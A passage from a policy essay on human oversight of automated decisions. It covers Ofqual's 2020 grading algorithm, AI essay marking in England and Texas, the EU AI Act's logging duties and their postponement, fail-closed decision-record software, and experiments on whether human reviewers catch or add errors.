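| A* | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | 0.36, rounded to 0 |
| A | 0% | +3.7 | 3.7% | 0.75, rounded to 1 |
| B | 10% | +3.9 | 13.9% | 2.78, rounded to 3 |

She gets an A, before any national adjustment. If one of the 60 earlier students had got an A*, the prediction would have been 3.5%, or 0.69 of a student. That rounds to one, so she would have got an A*. Her grade therefore depends on another student's exam result from up to three years earlier.

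Improving schools had a similar problem. After a consultation, Ofqual decided that the model would not reflect trends in a school's results, because it thought that including them could be unfair.

### Small classes

Ofqual accepted that no statistical model can reliably predict the grades of a very small group, so it gave teachers' grades more weight for small groups. It measured group size by the harmonic mean of the number of students in this year's class and the number of past students, an average that leans towards the smaller number. If the result was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. Between 5 and 15, the model blended them with its own prediction. For example, a class of 6 with 18 past students has a harmonic mean of 9, which gave the teachers' grades a weight of 60%.

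Using teachers' grades for small classes was a sensible response to weak data, but those grades were generally optimistic, so students in small classes tended to do better. Small classes are more common in private schools.

### Results day and the reversal

When students got their results on 13 August, 39.1% of grades were lower than their teachers had proposed and 2.2% were higher. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it, though a student can lose a university place because of a one-grade drop.

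The share of grades at A or A* rose from 2019 by 4.7 percentage points in private schools, 2.0 points in comprehensives, and 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges. The share of students getting at least a C was lower than their teachers had predicted by 10.4 points among the poorest students and 8.3 points among the most affluent.

These gaps don't prove that the model underestimated poorer students, because their teachers may have been more optimistic. Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data and found that a school's social mix had very little effect on the accuracy of the predictions. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries. But Ofqual assumed in these tests that schools had ranked their students correctly. It also couldn't test how well the blend for small classes worked, since schools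 had never before submitted grades of this kind.

The government changed its policy on 17 August, after protests and a similar reversal in Scotland. Students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

### Ofqual's defence

According to Ofqual, teachers' grades alone would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had predicted how students would perform on a good day. Every year some students have a bad day, so predictions that are reasonable for each student can produce implausibly high grades overall.

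Ofqual was more concerned about fairness between schools. Teachers had no national training or standard for these predictions, and some schools were more generous than others. A student whose school had been strict would have lost university places to equally good students elsewhere. The reversal brought that unfairness back, and strict schools had no chance to revise their predictions. The share of A-level grades that were A or A* rose from 25.2% in 2019 to 38.1%.

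This is a good argument for adjusting schools' grades, but it doesn't explain why nobody could correct the result when the adjustment was plainly wrong for a particular student.

### Who could change a grade?

Teachers ranked the students, head teachers approved the rankings, and exam board staff ran the calculations. But once the model had produced a grade, none of them could look at the biology student's work and give her an A*. Ofqual told the ICO, the data protection regulator, that the model involved no automated decision-making because teachers and exam board officers played a part. That position would be hard to defend under the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, which doesn't count supplying the data as human involvement.

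The grounds for appeal were narrow. A school could appeal if someone had used the wrong data or made an administrative error, or if its past results were a poor guide to this year's class, for example because it had recently merged with another school. Having a student who was much better than its earlier students was not enough by itself. Students could not challenge their teachers' grade or ranking, although they could complain of bias or discrimination. They could sit an exam in the autumn, but by then most university courses had started.

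The rules were only partly public. Ofqual had consulted on its aims and published an outline of the model, but it told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that the precise details would follow on results day, so outsiders couldn't test the formula on a case like the biology student's. They could still see the general problem. Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file of correspondence released under freedom of information law, contains a warning that students would "be judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit".

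Ofqual had also written the model it was supposed to regulate, so no separate regulator had to approve it.

A limited review before results day might have been feasible. The model lowered roughly 25,000 of some 700,000 grades, about 3.5%, by two or more. At half an hour each, checking them against coursework and mock exams would have taken about 12,500 hours, a week's work for just over 300 people. Ofqual could fairly object that schools set and mark their mock exams differently. The review would also have missed the biology student, who lost only one grade.

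### England requires a human marker

The 2020 model did not use any exam answers. Software can now mark essays, but Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explains that marking decisions require human judgement and that AI could introduce bias and errors that nobody can explain. The legal basis is the definition of an assessor in Ofqual's rules, quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking".

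Exam boards may use AI to check human marking. Tes' *Exams* reported that one board, AQA, planned to do this by comparing AI marks with examiners' marks.

Ofqual has kept this position in 2026. Its *Using AI in marking* (2026), published in January, calls AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". An updated policy on 16 July put more emphasis on innovation and growth, but Ofqual said its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to a notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

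The word "sole" is a problem here, as in Article 22 of the GDPR, because an examiner might confirm the software's mark after ten seconds. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, says that using AI as the "sole or primary marker" would break the rules, which may cover that case. But Williamson does not say how much human involvement is enough. A person could re-mark every answer, re-mark a sample, or only monitor the statistics. Re-marking every answer gives the most protection but removes most of the savings.

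The ban would not prevent a repeat of 2020. Ofqual's 2024 policy uses the term "AI" only for adaptive, autonomous systems, not for statistical modelling that supports human decisions. The 2020 model followed a fixed formula and did not mark any work. Ofqual has since asked schools to collect evidence of students' work under exam-like conditions in case exams are cancelled again. That evidence would help the biology student more than a rule about marking would.

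### Texas lets software mark first

The EU's AI Act classifies software that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk but allows it, and Texas already uses such software. The state's STAAR tests include short written answers and essays, and since December 2023 an automated engine has given most of these their first score. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, told the Texas Tribune in April 2024 that people would rescore about a quarter of the answers. These include answers that the engine scores with low confidence or that contain slang or words in other languages. The software's score stands for the rest unless someone challenges it.

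The agency trained the engine on about 3,000 answers that people had already scored twice. It expected to save $15–20 million a year and to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, down from about 6,000. The agency says the engine is not generative AI and doesn't keep learning from the answers it scores.

School districts complained after the first results. The Dallas Morning News reported that about eight in ten written answers in one high-school English exam scored zero in autumn 2023, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people did all the scoring. The agency replied that many students who take the test in autumn are retaking it after failing. That could explain much of the difference. Having people rescore a random sample of the zeros without seeing the engine's scores would be a better test than comparing the two seasons.

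Several districts sued in August 2024 to block the state's school ratings, which depend heavily on the tests. They argued, among other things, that nobody independent had properly validated the automated scoring. A judge blocked the ratings, but an appeals court later allowed the state to publish them, which it did in August 2025.

Parents and schools in Texas can ask for a person to rescore a test. This costs $50, which the state refunds if the score goes up. The fee discourages frivolous requests, but also discourages poor families who have good reason to ask. Texas plans to replace its STAAR tests with shorter ones in the 2027–28 school year.

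### What agreement with human markers proves

Supporters of machine marking usually cite how often it agrees with human markers. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, a statement from the e-Assessment Association, an industry body, describes a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked human marks on more than 91% of answers. The project covered tens of thousands of answers and sent those the AI marked with low confidence to a person. The association doesn't name the exam or say how close two marks had to be to count as agreement.

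That definition can greatly change the result. When Tamara Tate and colleagues compared ChatGPT with human markers in 2024, its scores for one set of essays, marked on a six-point scale, were within one point of the human score 89% of the time. They matched the human score exactly only about 40% of the time, while two human markers matched each other about 50% of the time. Current models are much more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to how well AI marks today, but the meaning of any newer figure still depends on which kind of agreement it measures.

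Human marking is also inconsistent. In a 2018 Ofqual study, the chance that a student got the grade a senior examiner would have given ranged from 96% in maths to 52% in English language and literature. The association argues that examiners get tired and their standards drift, and that AI could make marking more consistent.

But Williamson warns that agreement with human marks doesn't prove that a mark is valid. If longer essays usually get higher marks, software could match examiners' marks most of the time by rewarding length. It would then fail a student who wrote a short, brilliant answer, and students would soon learn to pad their essays.

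A high average can also hide differences between groups. In a 2024 study, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o score more than 13,000 essays. Its scores were about 0.9 points lower than human scores on average, but about 1.1 points lower for Asian American writers. If an exam board added 0.9 points to every score, Asian American writers would still average about 0.2 points less than they would with human markers.

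Students in England can challenge a mark and have it reviewed. Ofqual doubts that this would work well for AI marks, because the software's explanation may not reflect how the mark was produced. Some language models can also give the same answer a different mark when run again, so a student's mark might change even if nobody had found a mistake. A useful review would need an examiner to mark the answer again from scratch, preferably before seeing the software's mark.

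## Records: the EU AI Act's logs and software that blocks unrecorded decisions

From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require automatic logs from software that marks exams, scores borrowers, prices health insurance or screens job applicants, all of which it classes as high-risk. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it days beforehand. Developers are also building software that blocks a decision until a record of it has been stored. Both the logs and the blocking software address the problem that lost Uber its case in Amsterdam, where the company had a written protocol for human review but couldn't show what its reviewers had done.

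### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, binds providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. It also covers companies outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under the act's definition, an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce an output. The preamble explains that this excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as a program that rejects every applicant under 18.

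Annex III lists the high-risk uses. These are the ones closest to the decisions discussed so far:

| Area | Covered |
|---|---|
| Credit | Assessing people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except to detect fraud |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance |
| Employment | Screening and evaluating applicants, and decisions on promotion, dismissal, tasks and performance |
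| Education | Admissions, marking, placing students at a level and detecting cheating in tests |
| Public benefits | Deciding who may receive essential benefits and services, and reducing or ending them |

The insurance entry doesn't mention claims, so it apparently wouldn't cover a private European insurer that used a tool like nH Predict to stop paying for nursing home care.

A listed system is also not classed as high-risk if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only sorts incoming documents. The provider makes that judgement itself and must document it. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exception, so most systems that score credit or rank job applicants remain high-risk.

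### From the developer's files to the borrower's explanation

A software company that sells a credit model to a bank in the EU must first write technical documentation covering the model's design, data and testing. Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the company to keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. Under Articles 19 and 26, the company and the bank must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The bank stores its logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

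Article 86 lets a refused borrower ask the bank to explain the model's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when an employee made the decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant such a right, so it will add little for consumer borrowers, who can use the credit directive. It will matter more to rejected job applicants and students.

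The logging rule is weak on what the logs must contain. Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, which is a different aim from reconstructing one person's refusal. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the logs must identify the people who verified each match, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The act sets no minimum for credit, so the bank could argue that the time, the model version and the score are enough.

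### The postponement

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It postponed the duties in Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The proposal to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR is in a separate part of the same package.

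The amendment doesn't name Article 86, which on a plain reading has applied since 2 August 2026. But that article concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under the act before then.

The main argument for waiting is that the EU hadn't finished the technical standards that tell developers how to comply. A company that built its logging in early 2026 might have had to rebuild it a year later. Many governments also still hadn't appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules, although the deadline had passed in August 2025. When the amendment was published, only five countries had notified the Commission of a final choice of contact point, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Arba Kokalari, who helped steer the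 amendment through the European Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

Parliament's support for the pause fell from 569 votes for its negotiating position in March to 423 for the final text in June, when 174 members abstained, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026). The Commission had wanted the duties to begin only after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but they may again have to comply before the standards are finished.

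The case for delay is weakest for records. A developer may need a standard to know how accurate a credit model should be, but doesn't need one to store the score, the inputs and the time. Someone refused a job in 2027 may find that the employer kept no log and had no duty under the act to keep one, even though the amendment's preamble says the EU is not reducing the level of protection.

The exemption for older systems could outlast the delay. If a developer sells the first copy of a CV-screening product before 2 December 2027, it can go on selling that product without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Developers therefore have a reason to launch early and to describe later updates as minor. It is unclear from the amendment whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August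 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### What a record of one refusal must contain

Take the applicant who asked to borrow £5,000 and scored 0.84 when the bank required 0.87. Two years later she complains, and an auditor has to work out what happened. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, groups the necessary evidence under six headings: the context, the logic, links to other systems, the quality of the decision, any human override, and timing. For this refusal, the auditor would need roughly the following:

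| Item | In this case | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Application number, also on the letter | Whether the record belongs to this applicant |
| Inputs | The values the model received, with their sources | Whether the data were correct |
| Version | The model and the code that prepared its inputs | Whether the same inputs give the same score |
| Output | 0.84 | Whether the bank reported it correctly |
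| Rule | The threshold of 0.87, who set it and when | Whether the bank applied its own policy |
| Reviewer | Name, authority, documents opened, conclusion | Whether someone with the power to approve the loan saw the file |
| Reasons | The factors behind the score and a copy of the letter | Whether the letter gave the real reasons |
| Times | When each step happened | Whether the review came before the letter |
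| Later events | Corrections, complaints and reviews | Whether the bank responded |

The bank has to store the inputs as they were when it made the decision. If the record only links to the customer's current file, an auditor two years later will also see the payments made since then and may get a different score. Some systems store only a hash of the inputs, a short code calculated from them. The hash can prove that a separate copy is unaltered, but nobody can recover the inputs from it. The bank must also keep the version of the model that produced the score, because an auditor can't rerun the model from a version number alone.

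Solozobov points out that many logs let an auditor replay a decision but not judge it. With the inputs and the model, the auditor can reproduce the score of 0.84. To judge the refusal, the auditor also needs to know why the bank set the threshold at 0.87 and whether that threshold suited a loan of this size.

Recording the options the bank rejected, such as a loan of £3,000, can also help. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tested a record that lists the alternatives and the rules that eliminated them. It contained the answers to all six of his audit questions, while an ordinary log of permitted and blocked requests contained the answers to two. Chernov chose the questions himself, and the rules governed computer clusters, so the test is better evidence that such records help than of how much they help.

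### How long organisations must keep records

| Rule | Applies from | What must be kept | Minimum period | Time to bring a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | December 2027 | Automatic logs | 6 months | Set by national law; in Germany usually 3 years from the end of the year in which the person learned of the claim |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | December 2027 | The developer's technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market | As above |
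| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | January 2027 | Records showing compliance | 3 years | Generally 3 years, for the attorney general only |
| California civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Job applications and personnel records, including data from automated systems | 4 years | 3 years to complain to the state, then 1 year to sue after the state's notice |
| US Regulation B, consumer credit | In force | The application, the information used to assess it and the refusal letter | 25 months after the lender notifies the applicant | 5 years |

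California's record-keeping period best matches its deadline for complaints. Employers must keep records for four years, and an applicant's deadline to complain falls within that period. An employer that knows of a complaint must keep the relevant records until the case ends.

The American credit rule requires lenders to keep records for 25 months, almost three years less than borrowers have to sue for discrimination. The 25 months covered the original two-year limit for lawsuits, but Congress extended that limit to five years in 2010 and the retention period stayed the same. If a borrower learns in the fourth year that a lender's model penalised women, the lender may have lawfully deleted her file. The lender must keep the file beyond 25 months only if it knows of an investigation or a lawsuit.

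The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. That would be long enough for some German job applicants, who normally have two months to object to a discriminatory rejection and another three to sue. But if a German borrower is refused credit in January 2028, the logs could be deleted that July, while an ordinary claim for damages might remain open until the end of 2031. A regulator could argue that logs of credit scoring must be kept longer than the minimum. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so a borrower who asks after seven months might receive one that nobody can check because the logs are gone.

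The GDPR, by contrast, forbids organisations to keep identifiable data for longer than they need it, and the AI Act lets data protection rules override its six-month minimum. A lender that refuses 30,000 people a year holds the financial details of 62,500 refused applicants if it keeps files for 25 months, and of 150,000 if it keeps them for five years. A thief could steal those files, and the lender might be tempted to use an old refusal against someone who applies again.

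These are good reasons to restrict access to old records, but weaker reasons to delete them while people can still sue. The GDPR's right to erasure already exempts data needed for legal claims. After a few months, a lender could move each record to a separate store that only auditors and lawyers can open, ban its use for training or marketing, and delete it when the last possible claim expires.

### Rules that software enforces

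A retention rule works only if someone makes the record. An employer that forgot to log its reviewers' names can't reconstruct them later. One remedy is a policy decision point, a program that checks each proposed action against the organisation's rules before the action takes effect. It returns one of three decisions: allow, deny, or require approval. A second program, the enforcement point, carries out the decision.

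For the bank, a rule on refusal letters might read:

```
Action: send a loan refusal
1. Deny if the inputs, score, model version or reasons are missing.
2. Require approval if no authorised loan officer has approved
   this refusal in its current form.
3. Otherwise allow.
```

When the model proposes a refusal, the bank's system checks with the decision point before sending the letter. If the reasons are missing, the decision point returns "deny". If they are present, it returns "require approval", and the system holds the letter until an officer approves the refusal. The words "in its current form" matter because the bank might correct the applicant's income after that approval, and the new score would then need a new one.

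A decision point can also attach obligations to its decision. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a design from employees of a software vendor, expresses this as Eval(*q*, Π) = (*d*, Γ). Given a request *q* and a set of policies Π, the program returns a decision *d* and a list of obligations Γ. For example, the program might allow the letter on condition that the bank also tells the applicant how to request a review.

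Software can enforce only what programmers can express as a test. Chernov's first rule language compared one field with one value, such as "score below 0.87", and could express 3 of 49 real policies for computer clusters. Adding conditions that cover every item in a list, such as "the officer opened every document in the file", raised this to 28. California requires insurers' doctors to consider the patient's individual circumstances, which is much harder to express as a test.

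### No decision without a record

A decision point needs a database to store its records, and that database can fail. The designer has to choose whether the system then blocks any action it can't record (fail-closed) or lets the action go ahead (fail-open).

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested whether a fail-closed design keeps its records complete during failures. The decision point stores each decision before returning it, and returns an error instead if it can't store the decision. The records form a hash chain, in which each record carries a code calculated from its own contents and the previous record's code, so altering an old record breaks every later link. But if a crash erases the most recent records, the remaining links still match, so the chain doesn't reveal the loss.

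Shaw therefore had the program that sent the requests keep its own list of the answers, and compared the two afterwards. He sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds and caused a fault for part of that time, usually from the 20th second to the 40th. He repeated each of 13 faults five times and also did five runs without a fault.

| Condition (five runs each) | Requests | Decisions returned | Refused with an error | No answer |
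|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 11,139 | 11,139 | 0 | 0 |
| Database crashed | 11,139 | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 |
| Storage full | 11,139 | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 |
| Database slowed by 50 milliseconds each way | 11,139 | 8,609 | 2,321 | 209 |
| Decision point crashed three times | 11,139 | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 |
| All 70 runs | 155,946 | 125,112 | 29,166 | 1,668 |

Every decision that the program returned had exactly one record. To check that his comparison could detect a loss, Shaw also ran a weakened version that answered before the database had safely written the record. When the database crashed, that version lost the records of seven decisions over five runs, and the hash chain passed its checks every time.

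In a further test, an application ran its actions only after consulting the decision point. With the fail-closed setting, it blocked 364 actions during the faults and ran none without a recorded "allow". But the product's default setting is fail-open, so customers don't get this protection unless they change it.

Storing the record took about 45% of the time the server spent on each decision. At a light load, the median response took 28 milliseconds. One customer's system could typically handle 58.5 decisions a second, or about 210,000 an hour, while answering 99% of them within half a second. A mortgage lender would not reach that limit, but a company that screens card payments might.

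The greater drawback is that almost nobody got a decision while the database was down, although service usually returned within a second of the repair. Blocking a loan refusal only makes the applicant wait longer for bad news, but blocking the approval of an urgent treatment could do more harm than a missing record. An organisation could therefore block adverse decisions that can't be recorded and let favourable ones proceed, with a marker to show that the record is incomplete.

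Shaw built both the product and the test, and ran everything on one laptop. None of the fail-closed requests called for a denial or for human approval, so the part of the design most relevant to sign-off remains untested. He also tested only whether the system could store a record, not whether every field was filled in, so a record missing the officer's name would have counted as complete.

### What the records cannot prove

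A recorded "allow" doesn't prove that the action happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 decisions entered the chain although the answer never arrived, and another 4,548 answers came after the two seconds that the product's own client software waits. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank sent a letter must also check the bank's mail system. The decision point has no record of a refusal that an employee gives by telephone, and it can't verify that a payslip is genuine. A dishonest administrator could delete the newest records without breaking the chain, unless someone outside the organisation holds a recent copy of the chain's last code.

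Above all, the software can't establish that the approver thought about the case. An officer who approves every refusal without reading it will still satisfy the example rule. Solozobov concedes that his framework can't tell from the recorded data whether an override was substantive or ceremonial. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the related criticism that ordinary logs record inputs, outputs and versions but little about how people exercised oversight.

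A bank can collect better evidence of an officer's review by logging which documents the officer opened and for how long, and by requiring written reasons. This evidence is good for exposing neglect, since an officer who never opened the payslips can't have considered them, but it is much less useful for proving care. An officer can leave a file open without reading it, and can paste the same reason into every approval or have a language model write a different one for each.

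## Whether human sign-off catches errors

An officer who reads every file may still miss the model's mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and to stop the system, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. These requirements, like the act's logging duties, start in December 2027.

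Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank could meet these conditions without ever measuring how many wrong loan refusals its officers catch. A reviewer who knows about automation bias can still give in to it. The act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, and that rule has exceptions.

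### Reviewers who follow bad advice

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside ratings that the researchers had made up but attributed to a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The results may not carry over to a real product, but every radiologist could have checked the suggestion against the mammogram on the screen.

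*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Washington study that tested whether people would correct an AI's racial bias in hiring. The 528 participants, recruited online, had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for an interview. Two white and two non-white candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. The analysis covered 1,526 such choices. For well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice chose a mostly white shortlist 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white candidates.

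Participants' choices also reflected a milder bias based on how real language models ranked CVs. The AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. The advice influenced even some participants who called it poor. Participants who first took a test of unconscious racial associations were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, but the comparisons between particular groups were not statistically significant.

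Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, no single shortlist was wrong. A recruiter might reasonably use the AI's recommendation to break a tie, and the bias would appear only across hundreds of shortlists. Approving shortlists one at a time is therefore a poor way to find this kind of bias, however conscientious the reviewer is.

Reviewers may also miss the largest errors. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online prediction task in which some of the 292 participants could adjust the recommendation they received. Participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate, and letting them adjust it made the final predictions worse.

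### Reviewers who ignore good advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring or lending decisions for a living. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

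About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" model that did not. The researchers told them which model they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, so the warning made little difference. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

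Without AI, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. But because the generic model still reversed their preference between men and women, reviewers can apparently absorb a model's bias even when they ignore much of its useful advice.

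### Where people improved on the software

Seeing a higher algorithmic score made little difference to college admissions officers' decisions in a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). Two similarly accurate models scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and they gave different scores to 73% of applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. Among applicants with differing scores, those whose higher score was shown were only 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted than those whose lower score was shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

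The margin of error allows for an effect of up to about 1.1 points, so the score may still have mattered somewhat, since only about 4% of these applicants got in. The officers also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They read recommendation letters that the models had not used, and no score advanced or eliminated anyone automatically. Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the officers corrected any errors.

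Better evidence that people correct errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of child neglect and abuse and staff decide which to investigate. Lee and colleagues summarise two studies of this system. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues found that staff narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. The first result is stronger evidence that review caught errors, because a narrower gap doesn't prove that more decisions were right.

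Albright found that judges in Kentucky overrode the recommended bail terms in favour of harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Letting people override a score helps only if they have better information or judgement than the software.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose software gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects 40% of those errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions. The reviewer removes 20 errors and adds about 28, so the total rises from 50 to about 58, even though the reviewer was right about 97% of the correct decisions.

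In general, let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

ce > f(1 − e)

This is the same as requiring *e* to be greater than f/(c + f). For this reviewer, that is 0.03/0.43, or about 7%. The same person would therefore improve bad software and make good software worse:

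| Errors per 1,000 before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |
| 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |

Applied to the mammogram experiment, the formula gives a break-even point of 28% for very experienced radiologists and 51% for inexperienced ones. An inexperienced radiologist would have improved on the software only if the software was wrong more than half the time. But the experiment counted any wrong category as an error, including some that would do a patient little harm.

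Errors should therefore be weighted by the harm they do. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done harm *h*₁ and each error the reviewer adds does harm *h*₂, review is worthwhile when ceh₁ > f(1 − e)h₂, leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are all refusals of nursing-home care, and that a wrongful refusal does 10 units of harm while paying for an unnecessary stay does 1. The reviewer prevents 200 units of harm and adds 28.5, so review is worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors. At these rates, it is worthwhile whenever a wrongful refusal is at least 1.43 times as harmful as a wrongful payment.

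This is a good argument for laws that require a clinician to confirm denials but let software approve treatment. The argument is weaker if reviewers mostly catch minor errors, because the 20 corrections then prevent less harm than correcting 20 average errors would. Sele and Chugunova's result suggests this can happen.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 such policies, including laws and guidance documents. Green argues that the policies assume people can reliably oversee algorithms, which most research contradicts. He argues that they also make faulty systems look safe enough to use. An agency can promote its software as more accurate than its staff and, when critics object to the software's errors, reply that staff make the final decision.

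The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2016, when it allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to disregard the score, and upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence.

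Sele and Chugunova found some support for the claim that oversight makes people more willing to accept software. Two-thirds of their participants preferred an algorithm's prediction to that of an equally accurate person, and the share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the prediction. However, this oversight made the results less accurate.

Green would require an agency to justify a system in writing before using it. The agency would have to explain why the decision suits an algorithm, show that the algorithm is accurate and fair, and give experimental evidence that the proposed oversight works. The experiments would involve ordinary people first, then the officials who would use the system. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor those officials afterwards. It would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. One model is an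 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

For the Canadian department that pays disability grants, this would mean testing whether its officers notice when the model has misread a medical report. Canada's questionnaire can require an officer to make the decision, but it doesn't measure how well officers do this.

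The proposal would be slow and expensive, especially for small agencies, and a council might approve a popular but unfair system. It also favours the existing process, because Green's default when the evidence is mixed is to leave the decision to people, who may make more mistakes than the software. If officials working alone would get 100 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, the reviewed system with 58 errors is still a large improvement. A fair test would compare people alone, software alone and the two together.

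Better reviewers would answer only part of Green's objection. Some critics of police facial recognition think it is unjust even when it is accurate, and a reviewer who caught every false match would make the technology easier to defend.

### Rubber stamps and crumple zones

The term "quasi-automation" comes from Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* and means using people only to rubber-stamp an otherwise automated process. Wagner told Canadian legislators that a person may look at a case for only three to five seconds, according to openparliament.ca. The insurance doctors who signed denials spent 1.2 seconds on each, on average.

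The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, advises organisations to presume that decisions are automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to design their safeguards accordingly (*TechDispatch #2/2025*, 2025). This is guidance on good practice, not an interpretation of the law. Following it would stop an organisation from treating the presence of a reviewer as a safeguard in itself.

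*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a reviewer with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and those who chose it. The term compares the reviewer to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents involving automated systems.

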